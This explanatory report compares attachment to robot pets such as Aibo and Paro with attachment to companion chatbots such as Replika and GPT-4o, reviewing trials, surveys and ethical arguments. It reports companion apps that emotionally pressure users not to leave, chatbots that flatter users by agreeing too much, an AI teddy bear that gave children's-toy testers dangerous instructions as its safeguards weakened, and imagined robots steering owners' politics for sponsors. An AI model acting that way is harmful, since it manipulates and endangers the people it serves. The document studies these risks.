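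RoBoHoN talks, so it is not a robot pet in the usual sense. One participant had met a robot dog at her day centre and preferred RoBoHoN because it could speak, so a silent pet might be easier to give up. But many owners keep an Aibo for years, whereas residents in the Paro trial by Moyle's team spent an average of about six and a half hours with their seal. In another registered LOVOT trial, *The Impact of Socially Supportive Robotic Intervention on Loneliness*, researchers plan to assess 90 care-home residents before the robot arrives, when the programme ends, and one and three months later. If the robots are removed after the programme, these assessments could show whether losing one merely ends its benefit or causes lasting harm.

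### Whether people use robot pets compulsively

No trial of a robot pet appears to have measured compulsive use, in which a person keeps returning to the robot even though it disrupts sleep, meals or friendships. The closest evidence comes from *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (2026), in which Baisch and Kolling gave 29 older people Pleo, a robotic baby dinosaur, and asked them to record how much they used it each day.

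Most people used Pleo slightly less as the days went by, and lonelier people did not increase their use more than others. Some aspects of their acceptance of the robot also fell, particularly among those with little social support. Baisch and Kolling suggested that interacting with Pleo might have made people more aware of being lonely.

Boredom therefore looks more common than compulsion, which fits the decline in pleasure in the Paro trial. But two weeks is short, and compulsive use may be rare. If it affected one user in fifty, a group of 29 would more likely than not include no one affected. Individual patterns also varied widely, so average use could fall even if someone used the robot more and more.

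### Human contact and care staff

Critics also worry that robot pets might replace human company. A short-staffed care home might give a resident a robot seal instead of an hour with a nurse, and her relatives might visit less if she seemed content. She could then become dependent on the robot because she had lost other company, even if the robot was not especially compelling.

Robot pets tend to bring people together during sessions. Robinson and colleagues saw more residents join in discussion about Paro than about the dog, and *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* describes a controlled trial in which residents communicated better with nursing-home staff after using Paro. These findings don't settle the worry, because a resident can talk more during a Paro session and still see less of staff and relatives over the month.

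To find out whether robot pets reduce human contact, researchers would have to measure how many minutes staff and relatives spend with each resident in homes with and without robots. The main Aibo and Paro trials did not report this. According to *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, there is some evidence that robots for housework or remote communication can reduce family visits, but those robots do jobs that relatives used to come and do themselves. A robot pet does no chores, so it gives people less reason to stay away.

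The closest thing to data on workload comes from a 2026 trial in six Japanese group homes, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*. Over one month, 85 residents with dementia spent an hour with Paro either once or three times a week. Caregivers' burden fell, but the change in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. Staff might have felt less burdened because residents were easier to look after, or because Paro kept residents occupied while staff did something else. The trial had no group without a robot, so the drop in burden might also have had nothing to do with Paro.

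A robot pet can also take up staff time. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* describes how researchers who used Paro and LOVOT in Canadian care homes relied on families, students and staff to support the sessions. Moyle's team showed that a resident can use Paro alone for 15 minutes, which could help a busy home but could also make it easier for a home to cut staff. They advised against using Paro to replace staff time, and recommended it for periods when staff are inevitably busy elsewhere. That seems sensible, since the small effects in their trial would not make up for losing a person's company.

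### People with dementia, lonely adults and children

The evidence supports offering people with dementia a robot pet as a pleasant activity, with a soft toy as a cheap alternative, but not promising calmer behaviour or a better quality of life. Three of five controlled trials in the long-term care review found small reductions in agitation, and the other two found none. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* (2026) found seven studies of robots and quality of life. Two reported a significant improvement, but in a trial of Paro, quality of life declined in the robot group.

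There is especially little research on Aibo for people with dementia. *Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment* lists one study of 18 nursing-home residents, who had weekly visits of about three minutes for three weeks. People with advanced dementia may be unable to say that they miss a robot, so researchers studying dependence would have to monitor their sleep, appetite and behaviour after it was gone. Whether it is right to let them believe that the robot is alive is a separate ethical question.

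A trial period with a robot pet is reasonable for lonely adults without dementia. It may well help for some weeks, and there is no good evidence that it usually causes dependence. There is much less evidence about people who buy an Aibo, live alone with it and keep it for eight years. Because they chose and paid for the robot, these owners may benefit more than people who received one from a researcher, but they may also find it harder to lose.

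No controlled trial appears to have tested whether living with a robot pet improves children's wellbeing or makes them dependent. The evidence for Aibo is testimony. A hospital near Tokyo uses an Aibo to help persuade reluctant children to accept an examination. It "helps motivate the kids", Manabu Komori, an ear, nose and throat specialist there, told the Associated Press in a November 2026 story carried by ABC News. The hospital also uses real dogs, which need food and care and can be temperamental, but Komori was careful not to call the robot better.

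His account is believable, and a frightened child benefits from agreeing to an ear examination. But nobody compared these children with others who were offered a toy or a few minutes with a patient nurse. Children who meet Aibo in a waiting room also go home without it, so the hospital's experience has little bearing on a child who sleeps beside one every night.

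## How does bonding with a chatbot differ from bonding with a robot pet?

People can talk to a chatbot, ask it for advice and confide in it, while a robot pet gives them something to touch and look after. The chatbot is riskier in most respects. It is cheap or free, reaches far more people, and can change character overnight if its maker updates the software. The best trial suggests that using a friendly chatbot for a month makes people a little sadder to stop using it but doesn't improve their wellbeing. No study appears to have given similar groups either a chatbot or a robot pet for months and compared the bonds they formed, so the comparison relies on separate research about each.

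### What Replika's users feared losing, and what they lost

Replika is a companion chatbot that people use as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 of its users to imagine that it no longer existed. They asked the same about a pet and about each person's favourite car, app, brand, voice assistant and video-game character. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any of the other products but less than a pet (75). In a separate survey of 101 users, people felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative.

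Neither sample represents ordinary users. Replika's chief executive helped post the first survey in the company's official Reddit and Discord channels, and the second went to Reddit groups for Replika users. The list also left out robot pets, so the results don't show that people would mourn a chatbot more than an Aibo.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka removed erotic role play for users everywhere, and Replikas that had taken part in it began to answer, "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, positive posts from 24 to 60, and posts with phrases that suggested mental-health problems, such as "I feel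 alone", from 4 to 63.

Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022, so the update very likely caused the outcry. But those 63 posts were fewer than 1 in 150 of the posts after the change. All the posts together came from 3,784 people, when Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Some of the anger was about money, since erotic role play was a paid feature, and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

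### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was once the standard model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after they protested. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users campaigning under #keep4o called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

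*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English reactions to the first switch. One Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning", and an English speaker compared the change to losing a companion. Others complained only that the new model reasoned poorly or performed unevenly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) treats the campaign as evidence about how retiring a model, which companies might otherwise regard as routine maintenance, affects its users.

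The protests also suggest that attachment to a chatbot can be selective. Aibo owners who paid for repairs in 2014 had no new model to turn to, but GPT-4o's users had a successor in the same app and still wanted the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) takes its title from one user's words and quotes another, who had named the chatbot Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

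That user rejected a substitute. However, GPT-5 also behaved differently, so people could have preferred GPT-4o's manner without being attached to one particular partner. To apply Khan and Blagrove's test for selectivity, researchers would have to offer a user the same GPT-4o with that user's past conversations erased.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is several hundred thousand people, more than all the Aibos Sony is known to have sold. Many of these users may have liked how GPT-4o wrote without being attached to it.

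### What happens when researchers assign people a chatbot

People who post about a chatbot already care about it. Randomised trials give a better idea of what chatbots do to everyone else.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. People who began the study wanting company or support were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, but lonelier people were not.

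*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after a trial of Replika and word games, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But the trial is weaker evidence about people who seek out a chatbot, because they may be more susceptible than people who are given one by a researcher.

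Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, they found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent at the end than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavy use.

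People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence. The analysis adjusted for their starting scores, but participants chose how much extra time to spend. A breakup during the month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to spend time with the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

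The most direct test of engineered affection is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers used a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of a chatbot that differed in friendliness. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

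Like the trial that compared a working Paro with a switched-off one, this design isolates the feature that critics worry about:

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot, out of 100 | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 points higher by the twentieth |
| Sadness when conversations ended, out of 100 | 6 points higher on average |
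| Feeling understood and connected, out of 100 | 10 points higher on average, though the gap shrank |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, out of 100 | 6 points higher |
| Depression, anxiety and general wellbeing | No discernible difference |
| Loneliness and social connection | No discernible difference |

The moderately warm version of the chatbot had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put people off. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

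Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they consider an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. This pattern is weaker than dependence, and wellbeing scores did not fall. The average effects were modest, but this is better evidence that engineered affection produces a bond than anyone has for Aibo, because the researchers changed the affectionate behaviour and followed people for a month.

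### What surveys add

Trials of three or four weeks may miss harms that build up slowly. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports on research that tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months and found that talking to a chatbot did not relieve loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but it cannot rule out another cause, such as illness or losing a job.

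*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey, published in November 2026, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This is only a correlation, and Gallup's researchers warned that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that something else may explain both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use AI for company are not using it to replace all their human friends.

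Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on what the survey asks. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% of American teenagers had tried one, but this figure doesn't show how many rely on them.

Few surveys ask users of AI companions how they would feel if they had to stop using them. One that did, in May 2026, found that 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. More worryingly, 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. Nobody has published comparable figures for Aibo owners.

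### When the user says goodbye

Aibo whimpers when its owner leaves it alone. Some companion chatbots object in words when a user leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by holding 200 short conversations with each and saying goodbye at the end of each conversation. Another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side. The researchers then checked whether the app's reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to prolong the chat.

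Across five of the six apps tested, 37% of replies to a user's goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics, so a companion chatbot can function without them. The test does not establish that the companies wrote such replies on purpose, since a language model playing a clingy character could produce them without being told to.

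To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 3.6 messages. Those who read "I exist solely for you" stayed for 42 seconds.

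Curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer after the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither effect. In a sample of people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Staying an extra minute and a half is far from dependence, and people who meet a chatbot once may react differently from someone who has confided in it for a year. But the experiment does show that a chatbot can hold people's attention after they have decided to leave, without making them happier.

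### Speech, secrets and advice

Speech probably makes bonding with a chatbot riskier. An owner can tell Aibo about a bad day, but it cannot ask what happened next. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. After a month, their emotional health was also very slightly worse than that of the politics group.

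Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less emotionally dependent. The trials used different comparisons and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it remains uncertain whether confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent. The privacy risk is clearer. Aibo's cameras and uploads can reveal a good deal about a home, but chatbot users may type out their fears, debts and affairs.

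Unlike Aibo, a chatbot can also do harm through its advice, for example by encouraging a user to leave a partner or stop taking medicine. In the Gallup survey, 68% of young people had asked AI for advice, and more than a third of the companion users in the Elon survey said that their bot agreed with them too much, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Kirk and colleagues also point to lawsuits over the deaths of young users.

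People ask chatbots for advice, but it is less clear how much fondness for a chatbot makes them follow it. In the Oxford trial, warm versions of the chatbot raised a measure of reliance, which included acting on advice, by less than three points out of 100. But bad advice can do serious harm even if it affects few people.

### Memory, and who looks after whom

Aibo's memory mostly shows in its behaviour, while a chatbot can mention the name of a user's late mother. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations and found mostly no effect on attachment, although a shared past ought to strengthen a bond. Participants noticed the memory, but even without it, warm chatbots seemed more personal than cold ones, which may explain why memory added so little.

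This is good evidence about one month, but it is weak for predicting what happens over several years. Memory could matter more once a person has built up a history with a chatbot that would be hard to replace. For now, we have more reason to worry about a chatbot's warmth than about its memory.

People usually look after a robot pet, whereas they more often confide in a chatbot. Looking after Aibo could give someone a comforting routine or make her feel guilty about leaving it. Confiding in a chatbot could ease a bad evening or replace calling a friend. The roles can overlap. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people emotionally dependent on Replika often felt that it had needs they must meet.

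It is unclear whether a companion that asks for care is riskier than one that offers it, because nobody seems to have compared the two experimentally. Researchers could make both versions of the same chatbot and see which one people find harder to give up.

### Hours, money and numbers

The practical differences are easier to measure, and Replika illustrates them well:

| | Aibo | Replika |
|---|---|---|
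| Price | $2,899 in the United States in 2018, with three years of online service | Free for basic chat; $19.99 a month or $69.96 a year for more features |
| Reach | At least 170,000 robots sold since 1999 | About 2.5 million active users |
| Availability | About two hours on a charge, then three hours of charging | Whenever the user has a phone and a connection |

The Replika figures come from De Freitas and colleagues' study of its 2023 update.

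Unlimited availability raises the risk of excessive use. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) cites a Character.ai figure that its active users spend up to two hours a day with AI companions. The figure is self-reported, and only a small minority may spend that long. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged just over five minutes a day, so the trial reveals little about people who talk to a chatbot all evening. Chatbot use is also hard to compare with time spent around Aibo, since an owner can be in the same room as the robot for two hours without interacting with it much.

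Someone who abandons Replika after three years of annual subscriptions has spent about $210, far less than the price of an Aibo. But the low price also makes chatbots available to teenagers and to people who would never spend thousands on a robot, and a subscription gives the maker a reason to keep them coming back. The prices are well documented, but their effect on dependence is a reasonable guess.

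Scale matters most for regulators. A chatbot could do more total harm than a robot pet even if each user faced a much lower risk. For example, if 10% of all Aibos ever sold had harmed an owner and Replika had harmed 1% of its active users (both rates are hypothetical), there would be about 17,000 cases for Aibo and 25,000 for Replika.

### How the maker can change a companion

Companies can alter both robot pets and chatbots through software, but a chatbot has no body that stays the same when the software changes. This raises the risk of sudden loss, as reactions to changes in Replika and GPT-4o showed. Those reactions are good evidence that such changes upset people, but they can't show how many were badly affected or for how long.

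De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On average, users rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 if the companion turned cold, compared with 8 if nothing changed. The rating for a cold companion fell to 39 if they could go back to the old version. In another experiment, people also expected to mourn a companion after an upgrade that let it talk to thousands of users at once and fall in love with hundreds of them.

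Software also makes some losses easier to reverse. Luka restored the old Replika to existing users after seven weeks, but no engineer could have restored an Aibo whose parts had gone into other robots. A chatbot's maker therefore has more power than a robot pet's maker to remove or restore a companion.

### Does a body make the bond stronger?

Touch is the main thing a robot pet has that a chatbot lacks. Lee and colleagues compared people's reactions to a real Aibo and an on-screen version in *Are Physically Embodied Social Agents Better Than Disembodied Social Agents?* (2006). The real robot gave people a stronger sense of being with another social being. But when a second experiment prevented interaction through touch, the advantage disappeared or even reversed. A body may therefore help only if people can interact with it, and a robot that looks strokable but does not respond may disappoint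 them.

In *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015), Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments and found that people generally responded more positively to a robot beside them than to one on a screen, and that it persuaded them more. People responded similarly to robots and virtual characters when both appeared on a screen, which suggests that physical presence matters more than a robot's shape.

Most experiments of this kind measure first impressions, so they provide little evidence about who would grieve the loss of a companion after five years. They do suggest that putting a chatbot into a physical toy could make its advice more persuasive.

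Khan and Blagrove list ways a partner might regulate a person's body, such as reducing stress or steadying the heart rate through touch. Their account predicts that a chatbot and a robot that nobody can touch will produce the same pattern of effects, while a robot that responds to touch will differ only in effects that depend on contact. They also acknowledge research suggesting that sharing a physical space strengthens other effects, such as coordinating movement and attention.

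Nobody has tested the prediction. A good experiment would put the same language model into a phone app, a hard robot and a soft robot that responds to touch, then measure people's stress and their reactions when the researchers take the companion away. Until then, it is unclear whether touch makes a companion riskier. Touch could deepen the bond, but could also provide comfort without the dangers of conversation.

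### Toys and robot pets that talk

Some products combine a body with a language model. Moxie did so for children, and Loona, a wheeled robot pet from KEYi Tech, can use ChatGPT to hold conversations. Such products make any rule that treats robot pets and chatbots as separate categories less effective. A robot pet that only barks could also start giving advice after a software update.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, alongside other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, told testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards weakened during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour, about as long as a child might play with it.

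PIRG also found that some of the toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. This resembles the manipulative goodbyes in companion apps, except that a child may be holding the toy as it speaks. The tests are strong evidence that a toy on sale could say dangerous things, but not evidence about attachment, because adults did the testing and nobody followed children who had lived with the bear.

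After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy suspended sales and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Kumma was back on sale within weeks, after what FoloToy described as a safety review. Kumma's body could last for years, like an ordinary teddy bear's, but its conversation depended on both the toymaker and the company supplying the model.

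## Is it wrong to engineer affection that a machine cannot return?

Designing a robot to win affection is not wrong in itself if its owner understands that it feels nothing. It becomes wrong when the maker lies about what the robot is, aims it at people who cannot tell that it feels nothing, or uses the owner's fondness against her interests. Critics also fear that robot pets will make people worse at living with each other, which would be serious if true, but there is little evidence either way.

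### Sparrow's case against robot dogs

The best-known argument that robot pets are unethical was prompted by Aibo itself. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to plans to give lonely older people robot companions. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, accepted that such robots might make people happy and that some owners might even come to love them. His argument goes roughly like this:

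1. A real pet is good for its owner partly because it has experiences of its own. It can share things with her and be fond of her, and she can be kind to it.
2. A robot dog has no experiences and only imitates a dog's behaviour, so it cannot give her any of this.
3. She can therefore get the same satisfaction from a robot only by mistaking it, consciously or not, for something that cares about her.
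4. People owe it to themselves to see the world accurately. This is a weak duty, but it applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
5. A maker who intends this delusion, or can foresee it, does wrong by encouraging it.

Sparrow is harder on makers than on owners. He thinks an owner who finds happiness this way is foolish rather than unethical.

To show that happiness is not enough, Sparrow imagines connecting bedridden grandparents to a virtual-reality machine that convinces them they are dancing at balls and skiing. They would be delighted, yet few people would accept this as a solution to an empty life in a nursing home. The example is powerful partly because the grandparents don't know the truth and partly because the machine replaces everything else in their lives. He thinks it would be wrong even if they knew and chose to stay connected,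 but that is much less obvious. An Aibo owner, by contrast, can see that her pet is a robot, and she can still phone her sister.

Sparrow does not object to robot dogs as toys. He sees giving one to an ageing relative for entertainment as no different from giving a television or a spinning top. He thinks it is wrong, however, if the giver hopes or foresees that the relative will treat it as a real pet. Whether the gift is wrong therefore depends on what the giver hopes or expects, which makes his argument hard to turn into a rule about how robots are designed.

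The charge of deception is easier to apply to advertising than to the robot's behaviour. Promotional material that Sparrow attributes to Sony called Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Aibo had stored values that helped select its behaviour, so the claim about real emotions was false. A regulator could ban such claims and still allow the robot to wag its tail.

### Do owners think the robot loves them?

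Sparrow conceded that owners would usually know, at a conscious level, that their pet was a robot. This was plainly true of the forum members who discussed Aibo both as technology and as something with a mind. It was also true of Boutchia, an owner described in The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*. She had put an Aibo called Lila up for sale, but when a buyer turned up with $850, she felt so guilty that she kept it. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," she said, although she still felt protective.

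Sparrow would say that she feels guilty only because some part of her mistakenly believes, below the level of awareness, that Lila would mind. But people often react emotionally to things without holding any such belief. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and most viewers described the shapes as if they had feelings and intentions. The viewers probably did not think that triangles could suffer. Readers also cry over Anna Karenina while knowing that she is fictional.

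Some philosophers explain such reactions with Tamar Gendler's idea of an "alief", an automatic response that can persist whatever a person believes. Someone on a glass floor high above a street may tremble while knowing that the glass will hold. In the same way, Boutchia could have reacted to Lila without being deluded about her.

What owners do when they have something to lose is a better guide to their beliefs than what they say to the robot. An owner who thought her dog would suffer alone would hesitate to shut it down for a fortnight. Yet Donath (2018) points out in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* that many owners liked being able to turn Aibo off when they went on holiday. That makes the third step of Sparrow's argument weak for most adult owners. He could still say that they waste their affection on a machine, but he would then be judging what is worth caring for rather than alleging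 deception.

Some owners may half believe that Aibo missed them. In a 2012 reply to Sparrow, the philosopher Russell Blackford said it is unclear how insistent we should be about seeking the truth. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he agreed that ignorance of important truths can make a life seriously defective, but thought that some misapprehension may be necessary for health and success. Sparrow had already allowed that some self-deception does people good, so the two differ mainly over how much this particular error matters. It probably matters little if it only makes coming home more pleasant, but a good deal if it leads the owner to spend her savings.

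Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, questions whether "deception" is the right word. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* he identifies three assumptions behind the charge: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. Only the second clearly holds for Aibo. Aibo has no intentions, although its designers do, and nobody with normal sight and judgment would mistake the early models for living dogs. Sparrow himself wrote that Aibo's plastic surface and mechanical walk left little room for the illusion of life.

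Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology with stage magic. A magician's audience enjoys the illusion because it knows there is a trick. This enjoyment resembles the amusement that White and Katsuno saw at the temple services. But the comparison works only for people who know they are watching a performance.

### What people with dementia know

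People with dementia may not know that a robot is a machine. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia and physical robots. In many of the studies, researchers noted that people with severe dementia took the robots for real people or animals, while those with mild dementia saw them as toys or machines.

A person's view of the robot could also change from day to day, or even within a sentence. One participant sometimes recognised a robotic cat as a robot and sometimes, influenced by its purring and breathing, took it for a real cat. Another told a Paro seal "I love you" and also mentioned its batteries. So checking only once whether a resident understands what the robot is would not be enough.

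These mistakes sometimes caused distress. Some people heard a robotic cat's meow as a request and became upset when they could not give it what they thought it wanted. One person screamed and went looking for a robotic dog that staff had taken away to clean and change its battery. Others thought a robot was sick or dead because it had stopped moving. An owner who knows that the robot only needs charging avoids this distress.

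Most of this evidence is what researchers and carers thought was happening, and Wang and colleagues consider the lack of first-hand accounts a serious gap. A resident who asks whether the cat has been fed may be confused, playing along or just making conversation.

Staff can make residents more likely to believe that a robot pet is alive. In one of the studies, carers introduced the cat as a robotic pet and not a live animal. In another, staff asked a resident to keep an eye on "the puppy". A rule for manufacturers would not address this, because any deception here comes from the person handing over the robot.

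It doesn't follow that carers should correct every mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. Some ethicists accept small departures from the truth like this, but allow outright lies only as a last resort to protect someone from harm. A carer can notice when a comforting mistake becomes frightening and change course, but a robot cat will keep meowing. It would be sensible to introduce the robot truthfully, let the person enjoy it as she likes, and take it away if she starts to worry about it.

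Sparrow's objection is strongest for this group, since some of them are mistaken about what they are stroking. But insisting on the truth could be cruel to them.

### Bonds that run one way

Even an owner who knows that Aibo is a machine loves something that can't love her back. Matthias Scheutz, who studies how people interact with robots, argues in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* that this puts her at risk. He argues that human emotions evolved among creatures that had similar emotions. Empathy or guilt may stop a friend who is tempted to trick you, but a robot can win the same trust without any such feelings to restrain it.

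He gives the example of a hacker who takes control of a household robot and uses it to recommend products to an owner who trusts it. He suggests that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies" by exploiting people's emotions. His remedy is to build complex robots with emotional processes that could give them feelings about themselves and others.

The hacking example is realistic, but the hacker is the one who shows no guilt. He has the usual human emotions but ignores them because his victim is far away and he wants the money. Giving the robot feelings would not stop him if he could override those feelings, and the robot might then be able to suffer.

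Affection can also leave people open to exploitation when it is returned. Dogs seem to love their owners, and businesses make a fortune from the owners' feelings. Kate Darling gives examples in Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, an extract from her 2021 book *The New Breed*. Americans spent nearly $37 billion on pet food and treats in 2019, and a kidney transplant for a pet could cost $6,500. Thieves in Victorian times kidnapped dogs and held them for ransom. In each case, someone profits by controlling the dog or something it needs, whether or not the dog loves its owner.

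Scheutz later co-wrote a more moderate assessment with Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022). *Examining attachment to robots* lists one-sided bonds, deception and subconscious influence among the risks of attachment, but also recognizes benefits. It recommends rethinking people's relationships with social robots to keep those benefits as far as possible.

Could a one-sided bond be bad even if nobody exploits it? The philosopher John Danaher, who has defended friendship with robots, draws on Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness or pleasure and a deeper kind based on mutual goodwill and admiration. Danaher points out that we cannot see into our human friends' minds either, so we judge them by their behavior. If a robot consistently behaved like a friend, we would have similar grounds for calling it one. Even a robot that fell short could be a useful or pleasant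 friend alongside human ones.

The ambitious part of this argument hardly applies to Aibo, whose behaviour is much simpler than a friend's. We also have more than its behaviour to judge by, because Sony's engineers published how the early software worked. The modest part is more persuasive, since a companion can be pleasant without admiring anyone.

People also love plenty of things that offer no affection in return. Donath mentions worn-in jeans, temperamental cars and a table marked by a generation of family dinners. But she thinks Aibo is different. A seamstress has to use her imagination to think of her needle as having a personality, while Sony designed Aibo to seem conscious, so seeing a mind in it takes only "passive acquiescence".

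This difference is real, but it can't make Aibo wrong by itself, because novelists also design their characters to move people. Unlike a novelist, though, Sony can change the current Aibo after selling it and keep charging the owner to preserve its memories.

Donath also asks why anyone would play fetch with a robot. People throw balls for a dog because the dog enjoys it, but Aibo doesn't enjoy anything. The owner probably likes watching it find the ball, much as people like watching a model train go round, and her pleasure is real even though Aibo doesn't share it.

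### Whom the robot serves

Judith Donath, a designer and writer on technology, worries more about the people behind the robot. She calls the early Aibo "innocent" because its designers wanted owners to like it and play with it, and had no further use for that affection. Aibo's buyers owned all its parts, whereas she writes that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has customers and not owners. Alexa sits in people's homes but also sells them things and sends Amazon a record of what they ask for.

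A robot's loyalty depends on what its maker stands to gain, which depends on how the maker is paid. With a one-off sale, as with the early Aibos, the maker gets most of its money before the owner has become fond of the robot. It has a reason to make the robot look lovable in the shop and to exaggerate in advertisements, but little reason to keep the owner playing with it all evening or to look after the robot later. Hideko Mori's love for her Aibo gave Sony no power over her, and Sony still closed its repair service.

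Darling wondered how Sony would price Aibo's online subscription once American owners' three bundled years ran out. It could base the fee on the cost of its servers or on what a household would pay to keep its companion "alive". Suppose the service costs $5 a month to run and a devoted owner would pay $40 to avoid losing it (both figures are invented). No rival can run Aibo's online service and offer it for $10, as one could in an ordinary market, so the owner has to accept Sony's price or do without.

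Sony charged 2,980 yen a month in Japan, but judging fairly whether that price exploited anyone would require knowing Sony's costs. A subscription has one clear advantage for owners, because Sony keeps earning money only while the service works.

Advertising would create the sharpest conflict. Donath recounts that in 1836 the French newspaper *La Presse* began running paid advertisements, which let it cut its price, gain readers and make more money. A robot maker could do the same by selling a cheap robot and letting sponsors pay the difference. Without reading out commercials, the robot could show a liking for certain music or news over several months, and look slightly disappointed when its owner disagreed. Donath imagines a woman at home with three friendly robots that all favour the same political candidate and glance at each other when she voices doubts. Her attention would be worth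 more to the campaign the fonder she was of them.

Donath supports this forecast with experiments. In one from 1996, people answered questions about themselves less honestly when the computer had a human face and voice, apparently because they wanted to make a good impression. In another, on saving energy, a robot's approval or disapproval influenced people more than factual feedback did. Neither experiment tested owners who had loved a robot for years. They might be easier to persuade, or they might know the robot's habits too well to be swayed. Aibo would also be bad at selling things, since it mostly barks. The danger is greater with chatbots and robot pets that talk.

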